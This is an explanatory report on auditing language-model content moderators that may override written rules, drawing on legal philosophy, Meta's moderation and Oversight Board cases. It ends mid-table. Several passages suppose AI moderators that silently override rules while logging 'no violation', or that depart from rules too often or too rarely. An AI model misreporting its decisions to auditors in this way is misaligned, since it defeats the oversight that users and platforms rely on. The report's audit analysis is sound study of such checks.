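# Auditing AI content moderators that may override written rules

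## Rules, discretion and overrides in content moderation

Content moderation is deciding what may stay on an online platform. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and thousands of smaller services publish rules about what people may post, and people or software must then apply those rules to each post. For most of the history of social media, people did the difficult part of this work and fairly crude software did the rest. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do a growing share because they can apply a policy written in ordinary English to a post.

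A moderator that can apply a written policy can also depart from it. A platform may want it to, because written rules sometimes produce a result that none of their writers would defend, such as removing a post in which a woman repeats the insult a stranger shouted at her mother. An override is a decision to depart from the text of the policy because the moderator judges that following it would be wrong in that case. A discretion clause is written permission to override, with any conditions the platform sets.

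Overrides make a moderator's decisions harder to audit. If a moderator only applies the written rules, an auditor, meaning anyone who checks its decisions afterwards, can compare each decision with those rules. An override departs from the rules by definition, so the auditor needs another way to find out whether overrides are consistent and correct, whether they favour some users over others, and whether they change over time.

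### How a platform moderates a post

Content moderation starts before anyone posts, when a platform writes general rules for the public and more detailed guidelines for its reviewers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio company Spotify, calls this preparation operationalisation. It also includes collecting example posts, training the people who label them, and choosing the score at which software should act. Enforcement comes afterwards, when the platform applies the rules to individual posts.

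Suppose a user posts a sentence with a slur in it. Software checks it first. The oldest tools compare it with a list of banned words. A classifier, which is a machine-learning model trained for one sorting task, then gives it a score, say 0.93 for "probably hate speech". The platform immediately removes posts that score above a high threshold, leaves up those that score below a low one, and sends the rest to a reviewer, who compares the post and its context with the guidelines and decides. If the post comes down, its author can appeal, and a second reviewer looks at it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a handful of appeals go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions from outside the company.

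Language models can be used at nearly every one of these steps. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes them as specialists, because running a large one on every post is often too slow and expensive. Smaller, faster models go first, and the language model handles the grey area of sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment. These are probably also the posts on which following the text of a rule most often fails to give a sensible result.

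### Teaching a policy by labels and by text

A trained classifier learns the policy only through labelled examples. People read the policy and label thousands of posts as violating or not, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the output agrees with the labels. When the policy changes, the old labels still reflect the old policy, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old data is often impractical. Labellers also disagree with one another, but a few odd labels among thousands do little harm.

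Palla and colleagues call the newer method policy-as-prompt. The platform puts the text of the policy in the prompt, the input that the language model receives along with each post. The platform can then change a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. But Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which small formatting changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs or altering capitalization and spacing, changed the models' output. A policy writer also cannot tell from reading a prompt whether the model will apply it as intended. The usual check is still to compare the model's decisions with those of people.

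The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described much the same pair of methods in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand he uses or whether he puts the hat under the seat. A classifier trained on labels is roughly in the second boy's position, and a language model with the policy in its prompt is in the first boy's. Hart's point, however, was that the first boy has less guidance than he seems to, because general words also leave some cases unclear.

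A platform can give a language model discretion by adding a clause to its prompt. It can't do this with a classifier, though it can relabel some posts containing slurs as acceptable and retrain the classifier to pass similar posts. But the classifier has no separate step for judging that a post breaks the rule and then setting the rule aside, so an auditor has no overrides to count. The ease of editing a prompt is also a risk, because one changed line can alter thousands of decisions the same afternoon. Palla and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking such edits among the obstacles to auditing.

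### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule forbids or requires an identifiable act, such as "posts may not contain a word on this list". A standard names a quality or an aim, such as "posts may not be abusive", and whoever applies it has to weigh each case. Hart's example of a standard is the duty of due care in negligence law. One can list typical precautions, such as stopping, looking and listening at a road, but no list covers every situation in which care is due.

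Hart also explained that rules work where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything around it. Killing is his plainest example, because few circumstances change how people judge it, and a legislature can list those few as exceptions. Slurs seem to me much less suited to this kind of rule.

People quote slurs to report abuse, discuss them in classrooms and court reports, and use them about themselves among friends. Context changes how most readers judge the use of a slur, so a flat ban on the words will give bad results fairly often.

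Even a well-chosen rule has what Hart called open texture, meaning that in some cases its words don't settle whether it applies. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's less clear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why no drafting can eliminate such cases. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. Whoever wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars but never had to choose between quiet and children with toy cars, so the official who encounters the first toy car has to make that choice.

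Discretion is the room for choice that a decision-maker has. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word when he attacked Hart's theory, beginning with *The Model of Rules* (1967). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Dworkin on Hart's Model of Rules*, explain them with Dworkin's examples. A sergeant ordered to pick the most experienced soldiers has weak discretion, because applying the order's standard takes judgment. An umpire whose call nobody can reverse has discretion in another weak sense, that of finality. A sergeant ordered to pick any five soldiers has strong discretion, because the order contains no standard for choosing. People may still criticise this sergeant's choice as foolish or unfair, but they have to use a standard from outside the order.

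A discretion clause can give a moderator weak or strong discretion. "You may leave up a post if removing it would defeat the purpose of the rule" gives weak discretion, because an auditor can ask whether removal would have defeated that purpose. "You may leave up a post whenever you think best" gives strong discretion and leaves the auditor with no standard for checking the decision. Under either kind of clause, an override that nobody appeals is final, but its finality is not evidence that it was right.

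Dworkin's argument about judges bears on the second kind of clause. Judges sometimes refuse to apply a rule whose meaning is plain. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, the court refused to let a young man inherit under his grandfather's valid will because he had murdered his grandfather. Dworkin reasoned that some standard must govern when judges may do this, since otherwise they could set aside any rule and no rule would bind them. He concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules, here the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong, and that judges must weigh these principles. Even if one doubts this account of law, Dworkin's warning applies to moderation, because rules don't bind a moderator that may override any of them for any reason.

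### One post, five decisions

Overrides are easy to confuse with other decisions that have the same visible outcome. In each row below, the moderator leaves up the same post: "A man on the bus called my mother a [slur] this morning. She is 71 and now she won't go out."

| Decision | Text of the rule | Why the post stays up | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | No post may contain a listed slur | Removing a family's account of abuse would be a bad result | Rule match, overridden, with the reason |
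| Interpretation of a vague term | No post may use a slur to attack people | Repeating an insult in order to report it is not an attack | No violation |
| Written exception | No post may contain a listed slur, except to report abuse | The post reports abuse | No violation, exception applies |
| Mistake | No post may contain a listed slur | The moderator misses the word because of an unusual spelling | No violation |
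| Silent override | No post may contain a listed slur | Removing a family's account of abuse would be a bad result | No violation |

A rule match is a post that falls under the text of a rule, whatever the moderator decides about it. The post is a rule match in the first, fourth and last rows. A silent override is a departure from the rule's text that the moderator does not label or record as one. In the log, it looks the same as a mistake or an honest reading of a vague term.

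A written exception is the easiest kind to tell from an override. In baseball, a batter is out after three strikes unless the catcher drops the ball, and a full statement of the rule would include that exception, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. An umpire who applies the exception is following the rule, but would be overriding it by granting a batter a fourth strike out of sympathy.

The moderator who misses the word makes a mistake rather than an override, because it never judges the rule's result to be wrong. The same is true of systematic mistakes. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which some older language models consistently labelled too few posts as abusive across several datasets, while others consistently labelled too many. Even if a moderator with such a bias departs from the written rules thousands of times, those departures are mistakes rather than overrides.

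Interpreting a rule is hard to distinguish from overriding it, and there is a serious argument that no line between them exists. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells the 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases, fixed by ordinary language, and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but Fuller doubted that it was one for the purposes of this rule. He held that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. On that view, a moderator who leaves up the post about the bus under a flat ban on slurs has interpreted the ban correctly and has not overridden it.

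An auditor doesn't have to settle the disagreement between Hart and Fuller, only to adopt a convention. This report follows Hart and counts leaving a post up as an override when the ordinary meaning of the rule's words plainly covers the post, even if leaving it up serves the rule's purpose. A follower of Fuller can call the same decision a purposive reading and still want to know whether the moderator makes it for the right posts. In practice, the convention stops a moderator from presenting overrides as interpretations. If a moderator reads "contain" as excluding quotation for one post that quotes a slur, the auditor can check whether it reads the word the same way for every other post that quotes one.

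### Leaving up and taking down

A moderator can also override the policy by removing a post that the rule allows. Suppose the same flat rule applies to a post that says of the passengers on the bus, "You can smell when they get on." This is a nasty remark about a group, but it contains no listed word. A moderator that removes it because leaving it up seems wrong is overriding the policy, just like one that leaves up the post about the mother.

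Removing a post that complies with the written rule raises a problem of fair notice, because the user could have read the rule, checked the list and still lost the post. Hart noted that people who must meet a variable standard may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them. Negligence law operates despite this problem, and a platform could too, but a platform that publishes a list of words invites its users to rely on it. A discretion clause that openly covers removals would make them less surprising, but users still wouldn't know what to avoid beyond the written rules.

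Leaving up a post that the rule prohibits does not surprise its author in this way, since the author gets more freedom than the written rule allows. It may well surprise the people the slur refers to, who read the same rule and expected it to protect them. Lenient overrides can therefore harm people too, though not the same people as strict ones.

Whether a moderation decision interprets a rule or overrides it can depend on how the rule is worded. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) lists fast-changing code words, slang and emoji meanings among the things Meta's newer systems can adapt to. Removing a newly coined slur is interpretation if the rule bans "slurs" in general, but an override if the rule bans only the words on a list.

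### Meta's move to language models

These distinctions matter more because Meta is expanding its use of language models in moderation. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by June AI handled 50 percent of review tasks and Meta aimed for 90 percent by the end of the year. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), also based on the Financial Times's reporting, applies the 90 percent figure only to certain types of content.

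*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that its AI models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more actual violations. Both figures are relative, and the statement gives no base rate. If human reviewers got 10 posts in 100 wrong, for example, 13 percent fewer would be 8.7. Counting mistakes also requires a reference answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. By that measure, an override would count as a mistake unless an experienced reviewer would have made it too.

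Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They called the change a mess and said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. The employees were anonymous and gave no counts, and Meta disputes what they said. Still, their claims don't strictly contradict the 13 percent figure, because an average can improve while results get worse for the small class of difficult posts that overrides are meant for.

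None of this shows that Meta permits its models to override its written rules, though some of its human staff can make exceptions. Neither of the company's two accounts mentions a discretion clause, and Meta states that its Community Standards stay the same and only their enforcement changes. The models could still override rules silently, without permission. heise reports that Meta trained them partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. If those reviewers sometimes departed from the written rules, the models may have learned to do the same, but no published evidence settles whether they did. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), an October call for public comments, includes the question of how to test and audit such systems.

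### A platform with round numbers

A hypothetical platform reviews 1,000,000 posts a month under a policy that includes the flat rule against listed slurs, and 20,000 of them match that rule. Its moderator is a language model whose prompt contains the policy and a discretion clause. Under this clause, the moderator may leave up a matching post if removal would plainly defeat the rule's purpose, but must record that it did so and why. In Dworkin's terms, this is weak discretion.

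In a typical month the moderator leaves up 1,000 of the 20,000 matching posts under the clause and removes the other 19,000. The override rate is the share of rule matches in which the moderator overrides the rule:

override rate = 1,000 / 20,000 = 5 percent

Measuring the same overrides as a share of all posts gives 0.1 percent, which makes them look negligible because the total includes 980,000 posts to which the slur rule did not apply. The 5 percent rate also leaves out overrides in the other direction, where the moderator removes a post that no rule forbids. Those posts are among the 980,000, so the auditor has to look for them there. The rate also does not show which posts the moderator left up, since choosing 1,000 of the 20,000 at random would also give 5 percent.

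The 5 percent figure is also accurate only if the moderator logged every override as an override. If it had left up another 500 posts with listed slurs for similar reasons but logged each as "no violation", the log would still show 1,000 overrides among 20,000 matches. The true count would be 1,500 among 20,500, or 7.3 percent, and the auditor could find the missing 500 only by rechecking posts logged as "no violation".

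## Whether moderators should be allowed exceptions

If the hypothetical platform deleted the discretion clause, its auditor would not need to do all of this counting. The moderator would remove all 20,000 posts that match the slur rule, including the one about the woman on the bus, and the auditor would only need to check that the moderator had found the listed words. Legal scholars debated the same choice for judges and officials long before websites had moderators.

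### The argument for overrides

The argument for letting a moderator depart from the rules has four steps:

1. Every rule covers some cases that its purpose does not.
2. Rewriting the rule for each of these cases costs too much or opens loopholes.
3. A moderator can recognise the cases when they come up.
4. So a moderator who may override the rule decides better than one who may not.

Frederick Schauer defended the opening claim in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his example, a restaurant owner bans dogs because they often disturb customers. The ban also keeps out quiet dogs, and it does nothing about other disturbances. Any rule has both problems, because it picks out a feature that usually, but not always, accompanies what its writer cares about. Slurs usually accompany attacks on people, but not in the post about the bus.

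A platform can't rewrite its rules to include an exception for every unusual post. The legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between rules and standards as a question of timing in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, someone works out what the law requires before people act, whereas a standard leaves much of that work until a case arises. Doing the work early is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, but it is largely wasted on a situation that comes up once a year.

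Exceptions also create loopholes. If the platform exempts posts that report abuse, a user could write, "Someone called my neighbour a [slur] today, and honestly, about time." The post fits the exception because it reports abuse, but its author clearly endorses that abuse.

Kaplow's analysis also limits the argument. A rule can be as detailed as its writer likes, so if the moderator overrides the slur rule for the same reason every week, the platform can justify the effort of writing that reason into the rule as an exception. Overrides are easiest to defend in cases that are rare or that nobody foresaw.

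Some moderators are better placed than others to recognise such cases. A typical commercial reviewer has only seconds for each decision and must remember policies that change frequently (Blackwell, 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*). A language model can read a whole thread in that time. One of Kaplow's main reasons for preferring rules where cases are numerous was the effort of judging each one. Using a model reduces that effort, but this doesn't establish that the model judges well.

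How well it has to judge is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of overrides that are right, and let *w* be how many times worse it is to leave up a post that should have come down than to remove one that should have stayed. Without the clause, the moderator would remove all 1,000 of the posts it now spares each month, and 1,000*p* of those removals would be bad. With the clause, it wrongly leaves up 1,000(1 − *p*) posts. The clause improves the results when

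*p* > *w*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If leaving up an attack is as bad as removing a report of one, more than half of the overrides have to be right for exceptions to do more good than harm. If it is three times as bad, more than three quarters have to be right. The platform can't know whether enough of the overrides are right unless somebody checks them. This calculation also leaves out any harm that doesn't show up in a single post.

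### The argument against overrides

The opposing argument is mostly about those other costs:

1. Users can rely on a rule only as far as moderators follow it.
2. Overrides let posts that the rule treats alike come out differently.
3. A platform that lets moderators set its rules aside loses some control over them.
4. Moderators make mistakes about when to override.
5. So a platform may do better to put up with the rule's occasional bad results.

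The equal-treatment argument for a flat ban is weaker than it looks, because the ban treats an attack and a complaint about an attack alike if both contain the word. Someone who thinks purpose is what matters will call this unequal treatment. But the presence of a word is easy to verify, and two moderators may disagree about whether two posts have the same purpose.

Control is a more serious concern. Schauer regarded rules as a way of allocating power. A rule-writer who doesn't trust or doesn't know the people applying a rule can use it to keep certain decisions from them. A platform that hires reviewers through outside vendors is in this position, and so is one that uses a language model whose judgment it has barely tested. The risk is larger with a model, because an odd idea of when slurs are harmless can affect every matching post on the platform rather than just the posts in one reviewer's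 queue.

Meta has given some testimony that moderators do err in this way. In reply to recommendations from the Oversight Board, it said it had not let larger groups of reviewers make context-specific decisions because doing so had reduced the quality and consistency of review. Meta published no figures with this claim, and it has a reason to prefer the cheaper arrangement. The claim is still plausible, since context-specific decisions need knowledge and time that most reviewers don't have.

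Schauer's own position on legal rules leaves some room for overrides. A decision-maker may treat a rule as a strong presumption, following it even when the result is somewhat worse than ideal and departing from it only when the result is seriously wrong. The word "plainly" in the hypothetical platform's discretion clause sets this threshold. A moderator is no longer treating the rule as a rule if it overrides it whenever leaving a post up seems slightly better than removing it.

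People who work in moderation value both rules and judgment. Blackwell ran workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society, who agreed that good moderation is consistent and contextual, among other things, and that companies fail to achieve this.

### Davis on controlling discretion

*Discretionary Justice* (1969), by the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, is about police officers, prosecutors and other officials, most of whose decisions no court ever reviews. Davis thought that justice in individual cases often needs discretion. To avoid its worst effects, he wanted to remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest, and he described three ways to control it.

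Confining discretion means setting limits on what an official may choose. Structuring it means governing how the official chooses within those limits, mainly through openness: published policies, stated findings and reasons, and precedents that people can read. Checking it means having someone else review the choice, such as a supervisor, an appeal body or a court.

On the hypothetical platform, the discretion clause allows the moderator to make exceptions only by leaving posts up, and only where removal would plainly defeat the rule's purpose. The clause also structures this discretion by requiring the moderator to record a reason, but it does not provide for checking the moderator's decisions.

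Davis argued that discretion to be lenient needs no less control than other discretion, even if it only spares people, because the power to be lenient is also a power to discriminate. An official who may let anyone off has to choose whom to let off.

### Sri Lanka's missing medicines

Meta's human staff have overridden the company's written rules for years, and the Oversight Board has examined some of these overrides closely. Its *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) decision gives the fullest account.

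In April 2022 a user posted an image with a "donate" button on the Facebook page of a Sri Lankan medical trade union. The caption told people they could give drugs and medical products to the country through a link. The link led to the union's website, which said a donor needed a letter from the recipient, an invoice listing the drugs, and a scan of the label. Sri Lanka imports 85 percent of its medical supplies and had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. Doctors said hospitals were running short of medicines. The post had more than 80,000 views, and nobody reported it.

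Meta's rule on restricted goods forbids users to ask for pharmaceutical drugs, but it has an exception for posts that discuss the affordability, accessibility or efficacy of drugs in a medical context. Meta's internal guidelines gave examples of the exception, such as a discount on a prescription or a tip about which pharmacy sells an allergy drug. The Board concluded that the appeal for donations fell outside the exception and broke the rule. Meta had not published the examples, so users could not have worked this out, and might have supposed that a national shortage was a matter of accessibility.

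Staff monitoring the crisis found the post and escalated it twice, until it reached the team that writes Meta's content policies. That team applied what Meta calls a "spirit of the policy" allowance, which permits a post when a strict reading of the rule would conflict with the rule's stated rationale and Meta's values. This rule was meant to encourage safety and deter harmful activity. Meta reasoned that, in a country without medicines, letting people ask for them was safer than forbidding it.

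The allowance was "scaled", meaning that it covered every post in Sri Lanka offering or asking for drugs. Meta introduced it on 27 April 2022 for two weeks and renewed it repeatedly until 10 November, when its teams judged that the shortage had eased enough for the risk of abuse to outweigh the benefit. Only internal specialists could override the rule in this way. Ordinary reviewers then applied the temporary exception, which users couldn't see.

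The Board agreed with the result. It took seriously the World Health Organization's warning that donated drugs may be expired or badly stored and can burden a country already in crisis, but held that the acute need outweighed these risks. It also accepted that a company moderating on this scale needs some catch-all allowance to prevent clear injustices.

The Board objected to how Meta handled the allowance. Meta had not mentioned it in its Community Standards or anywhere else that users could read. It had no clear criteria for issuing or ending allowances, and told the Board that the criteria varied with the policy and the crisis. It did not tell people who reported a post that an allowance had kept it up. The Board called secret, discretionary exemptions incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities, which require that people be able to find out what the rules are.

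The Board also warned that the allowance might inadvertently discriminate by language. Meta had explained that, because of how it routes posts to reviewers, the allowance might cover Sinhala posts from outside Sri Lanka. It did not mention posts in Tamil, the country's other official language, most of whose speakers belong to the Tamil and Muslim minorities. If the routing worked as Meta described, an appeal for medicines posted from abroad could have stayed up in Sinhala but would have been removed in Tamil. Neither the Board nor Meta established that this had happened.

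The case mostly supports the argument for overrides. The rule clearly covered the post, but applying it would have gone against the rule's purpose, and people with the right knowledge saw this. The case gives weaker support to the premise that rewriting the rule would have been too burdensome. Meta told the Board of similar allowances for drug donations in Lebanon in 2021, Cuba in 2022 and Ukraine from February 2022, and of others during the pandemic for oxygen or particular COVID-19 medicines in five Asian countries. A shortage of medicines in a crisis was therefore no longer an unforeseen case. As Kaplow might have, the Board advised Meta to consider a written exception wherever it keeps using an allowance for the same purpose.

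Meta refused the recommendation to notify people who report a post that an allowance protects, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status list updated on 7 August 2026. It has been slow to act on the other three recommendations from the case, which were to explain the allowance in the Community Standards, publish the criteria with a list of past scaled allowances, and publish totals by region and language. Meta accepted these at least in part in May 2023, but more than three years later the list still has all three "in progress". Reporting on the second half of 2025, Meta wrote that it was still considering how best to share the totals.

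### The newsworthiness allowance

Meta is more open about its other general exception. In October 2016, after worldwide criticism for removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, it began to allow some posts that break its rules if they are newsworthy and in the public interest. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, staff weigh the public interest against the risk of harm. They ask whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or expresses a view in a current political debate. They also consider whether the speech concerns politics, whether the country has a free press, and the country's circumstances, such as an election or a war.

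One of its published examples resembles the post about the bus. Colombian news outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality at a protest, and someone in the background could be heard using a slur. The video broke the hate speech rule, but Meta left it up because its value to the public outweighed the harm of an incidental slur.

Meta also publishes counts, each for the year from 1 June to 1 June:

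| Year | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | not given |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

Politicians' share of the allowances more than tripled between the second year and the fourth, mainly because allowances for everyone else fell from 60 to 24. Meta says it does not presume that anyone's speech is newsworthy, including politicians'. That claim can't be tested with these counts, because they leave out the posts that Meta considered and refused. If politicians also made up 45 percent of the refusals, their share of the allowances would not suggest that Meta favored them.

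The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting*, a 2026 decision, is about one use of the allowance. A Russian activist, freed in a prisoner swap and living in Germany, tried to burn his passport at a press event, then tore it up. A German news agency posted a photograph in which the page with his personal details was legible. Meta's privacy rule forbids posting such details without exception, even when they are the poster's own, but the company's specialists left the photograph up as newsworthy.

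A majority of the Board agreed, because the man had staged the protest for the press to gain publicity. A minority thought the risk of fraud and harassment was too great and that the agency could have reported the protest without showing the passport details. It added that burning the passport, as he had first intended, would have destroyed those details. Both sides had the same facts and criteria, and plenty of time. Their disagreement supports the claim that moderators differ about when to override the rules, though it doesn't show that either side was careless.

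The Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors on its list against one another. Meta answered on 7 August 2026 that it would take no further action. Users and anyone auditing the allowance therefore know which factors count, but not how much weight Meta gives each one. The list also excludes very little, because nearly every contested post involves politics or some circumstance of its country. In practice, Meta has close to what Dworkin calls strong discretion, even though its discretion is weak on paper.

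The Board also wanted a written exception for adults who reveal their own details as political expression. Meta had told it that exceptions based on intent are hard to apply evenly across billions of posts, and that malicious users would claim to be protesting. Meta nonetheless agreed to implement the exception in part. Its worry about loopholes is fair, but it applies to overrides as well, since a user can just as easily pretend to be protesting when a moderator has discretion. The newsworthiness allowance is protected because a small group of specialists decides each case.

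When so few specialists can grant exceptions, they miss cases or decide them unevenly. The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerns a Voice of America documentary that identified child victims of crimes in the 1990s. Meta removed it for breaking a child protection rule, but the Board's majority held that Meta should have granted a newsworthiness allowance. The Board's *New Decision Reveals Meta’s Uneven Treatment of News Reporting* covers posts about the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate. Meta kept two of them up as newsworthy and removed another from Instagram, arguing that the post sensationalised the footage by mentioning that it had gone viral. The Board found no material difference between the removed post and the two that stayed up.

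### Cross-check and the users who get a second look

Several human reviewers decided that the passport photograph broke the privacy rule. Meta would probably have removed an ordinary user's post at that point, but this one went on to specialists because the news agency was covered by cross-check, a programme that gives posts by high-profile users extra review before Meta removes them.

Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes the system as a way to prevent over-enforcement, meaning wrongful removals. The Wall Street Journal revealed the system's scale using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*, the newspaper reported that the system shielded millions of prominent people from normal enforcement and exempted some of them from the rules altogether. Platformer's *The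 real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that the newspaper had obtained. The reviewers called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote that people on the list could break the rules "without any consequences".

An exemption like that depended on who was posting. Nobody looked at a post and judged that removing it would be wrong, so the exemption isn't an override in the sense used here. The extra review is meant to catch mistakes, and a second reviewer may find that the post broke no rule. But the review also brings the post to people who can override the rules.

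The Oversight Board's *Meta's cross-check program*, an advisory opinion of December 2022, describes a system that gave some users better access to exceptions than others. Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Some form of additional review is reasonable at that volume. But posts from users on the program's lists went to reviewers who could apply all of Meta's policies, including the exceptions, and other users' posts were much less likely to reach those reviewers. The criteria for listing business partners and government leaders were clear, while journalists and civil society groups had less clear paths to being listed. Listed users' posts also stayed up while awaiting a decision, which took more than five days on average.

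The Board concluded that Meta's cross-check programme was built more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta could not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The Board pointed out that without that information, nobody could tell whether the programme corrected errors or let Meta get around its own policies.

Cross-check therefore supports Davis's worry about leniency. Even if the specialists had judged every post perfectly, the overrides would still have gone mostly to the users whose posts reached them. An auditor who checks only how well moderators use their discretion would miss this.

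According to its own status list, Meta has since established criteria for removing accounts from the lists and for auditing them, though it adopted the Board's versions only in part. It refused to publicly mark most listed accounts or let users apply to be listed. It also declined to publish its detailed listing criteria, saying people would use them to manipulate the system. At the end of 2025, Meta reported that it could measure the programme's false positives and was validating the figures before deciding how to publish them.

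### "Ignore all rules"

Under "Ignore all rules", one of Wikipedia's oldest policies, volunteer editors should disregard any rule that prevents them from improving or maintaining the encyclopedia. Any editor may invoke the policy, which doesn't list factors to weigh or reserve the decision for specialists.

This discretion clause does terribly on Davis's first test because it confines almost nothing. It works tolerably because editors' decisions are so heavily checked. Every edit stays in a public history under its author's username or another identifier, and almost any other editor can undo it. When editors debate whether to delete an article, anyone who wants to keep it despite the usual requirements has to say so openly and persuade the rest. An experienced editor, often an administrator, then weighs the arguments and closes the debate, and anyone who thinks the decision was wrong can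 ask for a review.

Meta tightly limits who may decide on allowances, and outsiders can check little of what is decided, which is almost the reverse of Wikipedia's arrangement. A platform can't reproduce that arrangement just by copying Wikipedia's sentence about ignoring rules. A language model told to ignore any rule that stands in the way of good moderation would have a Wikipedia editor's freedom without many other editors watching what it does.

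### What a prompt leaves out

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators debate hard cases, members appeal, and norms change as people discuss them. A platform that puts its policy into a prompt loses this discussion, even though it keeps the written rules. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules also lose the knowledge they gained from applying them, and a community may start rewording its rules to suit the model.

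One reply is that overrides are meant to partly replace the discussions human moderators have about hard cases. In those discussions, moderators often conclude that the rule doesn't suit the case, and a discretion clause lets a model act on the same conclusion. Without the clause, the model would apply the rule more rigidly than a human team would.

The reply works for the individual post but for little else. Deliberation also determines who has a say in the decision, and the people who took part can later defend it or change their minds. Neumann and colleagues hold that a language model should only assist people or supplement their deliberation, because it can't take responsibility for what it decides. A discretion clause increases what the model would have to take responsibility for.

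They also raise a technical objection that applies to the clause itself. A platform's prompt has lower priority than the model developer's instructions, and models don't follow prompts reliably enough for anyone to guarantee the outcome. The clause is part of that prompt, so permitting overrides only when removal would "plainly" defeat the rule's purpose doesn't ensure that the model will override only then. Experiments are needed to find out how models use such permission.

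This doesn't rule out letting a model override the rules, but it means the discussion has to happen elsewhere, for instance among the people who write the criteria and those who review the results.

### What a discretion clause needs

If a platform keeps its discretion clause, both arguments support the same additions. The clause should state the purpose of the rule it qualifies. The argument for overrides relies on cases where following a rule doesn't serve its purpose, and a moderator can't identify those cases if nobody has told it what the rule is for. Meta's staff could justify the Sri Lankan allowance because the drug rule had a stated rationale. The hypothetical platform's clause refers to "the rule's purpose" without naming one, so the platform should add a sentence such as "This rule exists to stop people from using slurs to demean others."

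It also needs published criteria, because secrecy makes even a defensible exception unpredictable. Meta's fear of manipulation is a reason to withhold some details, such as the signals it uses to detect coordinated accounts, but a poor reason to hide from users that an exception exists or what kind of post it covers. The criteria should also indicate how much weight each one carries, for example that a post which itself demeans the people the slur refers to doesn't qualify, however newsworthy it is.

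Finally, someone other than the moderator has to check its decisions, both those in which it used the clause and those in which it didn't. Checking the 1,000 recorded overrides can reveal posts that the moderator should have removed, but a post that deserved an exception and didn't get one, like the Pakistani documentary, would be among the 19,000 removals.

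## How language models behave when they may depart from a rule

The hypothetical platform's moderator uses its discretion clause on 1,000 of the 20,000 posts that match the slur rule, or 5 percent. To judge whether that is too many or too few, an auditor has to know how many of the 20,000 posts deserved an exception and whether the moderator picked those posts. Each row below describes a different moderator that made 1,000 overrides.

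| Moderator | Posts that deserve an exception | Rightly left up | Wrongly left up | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides too little | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Overrides too much | 400 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Overrides the wrong posts | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 380 |

Researchers have tested what language models do when a rule gives a bad result, mostly with problems from shops, offices and courts. Most results suggest that an auditor should expect too few overrides, but the number depends heavily on how the instructions are worded.

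### Torn shirts and expensive flour

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave people and language models ten short problems. Each has a policy, a case that violates it, and a yes-or-no question. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn.

Each problem had six versions, which differed in how far the case departed from the policy or how good the excuse was. In one problem, a friend who wants flour for a birthday cake has set a limit of $10, and the cheapest flour in the store costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the version. The 303 human participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered all ten problems, in randomly chosen versions.

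| Policy | Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
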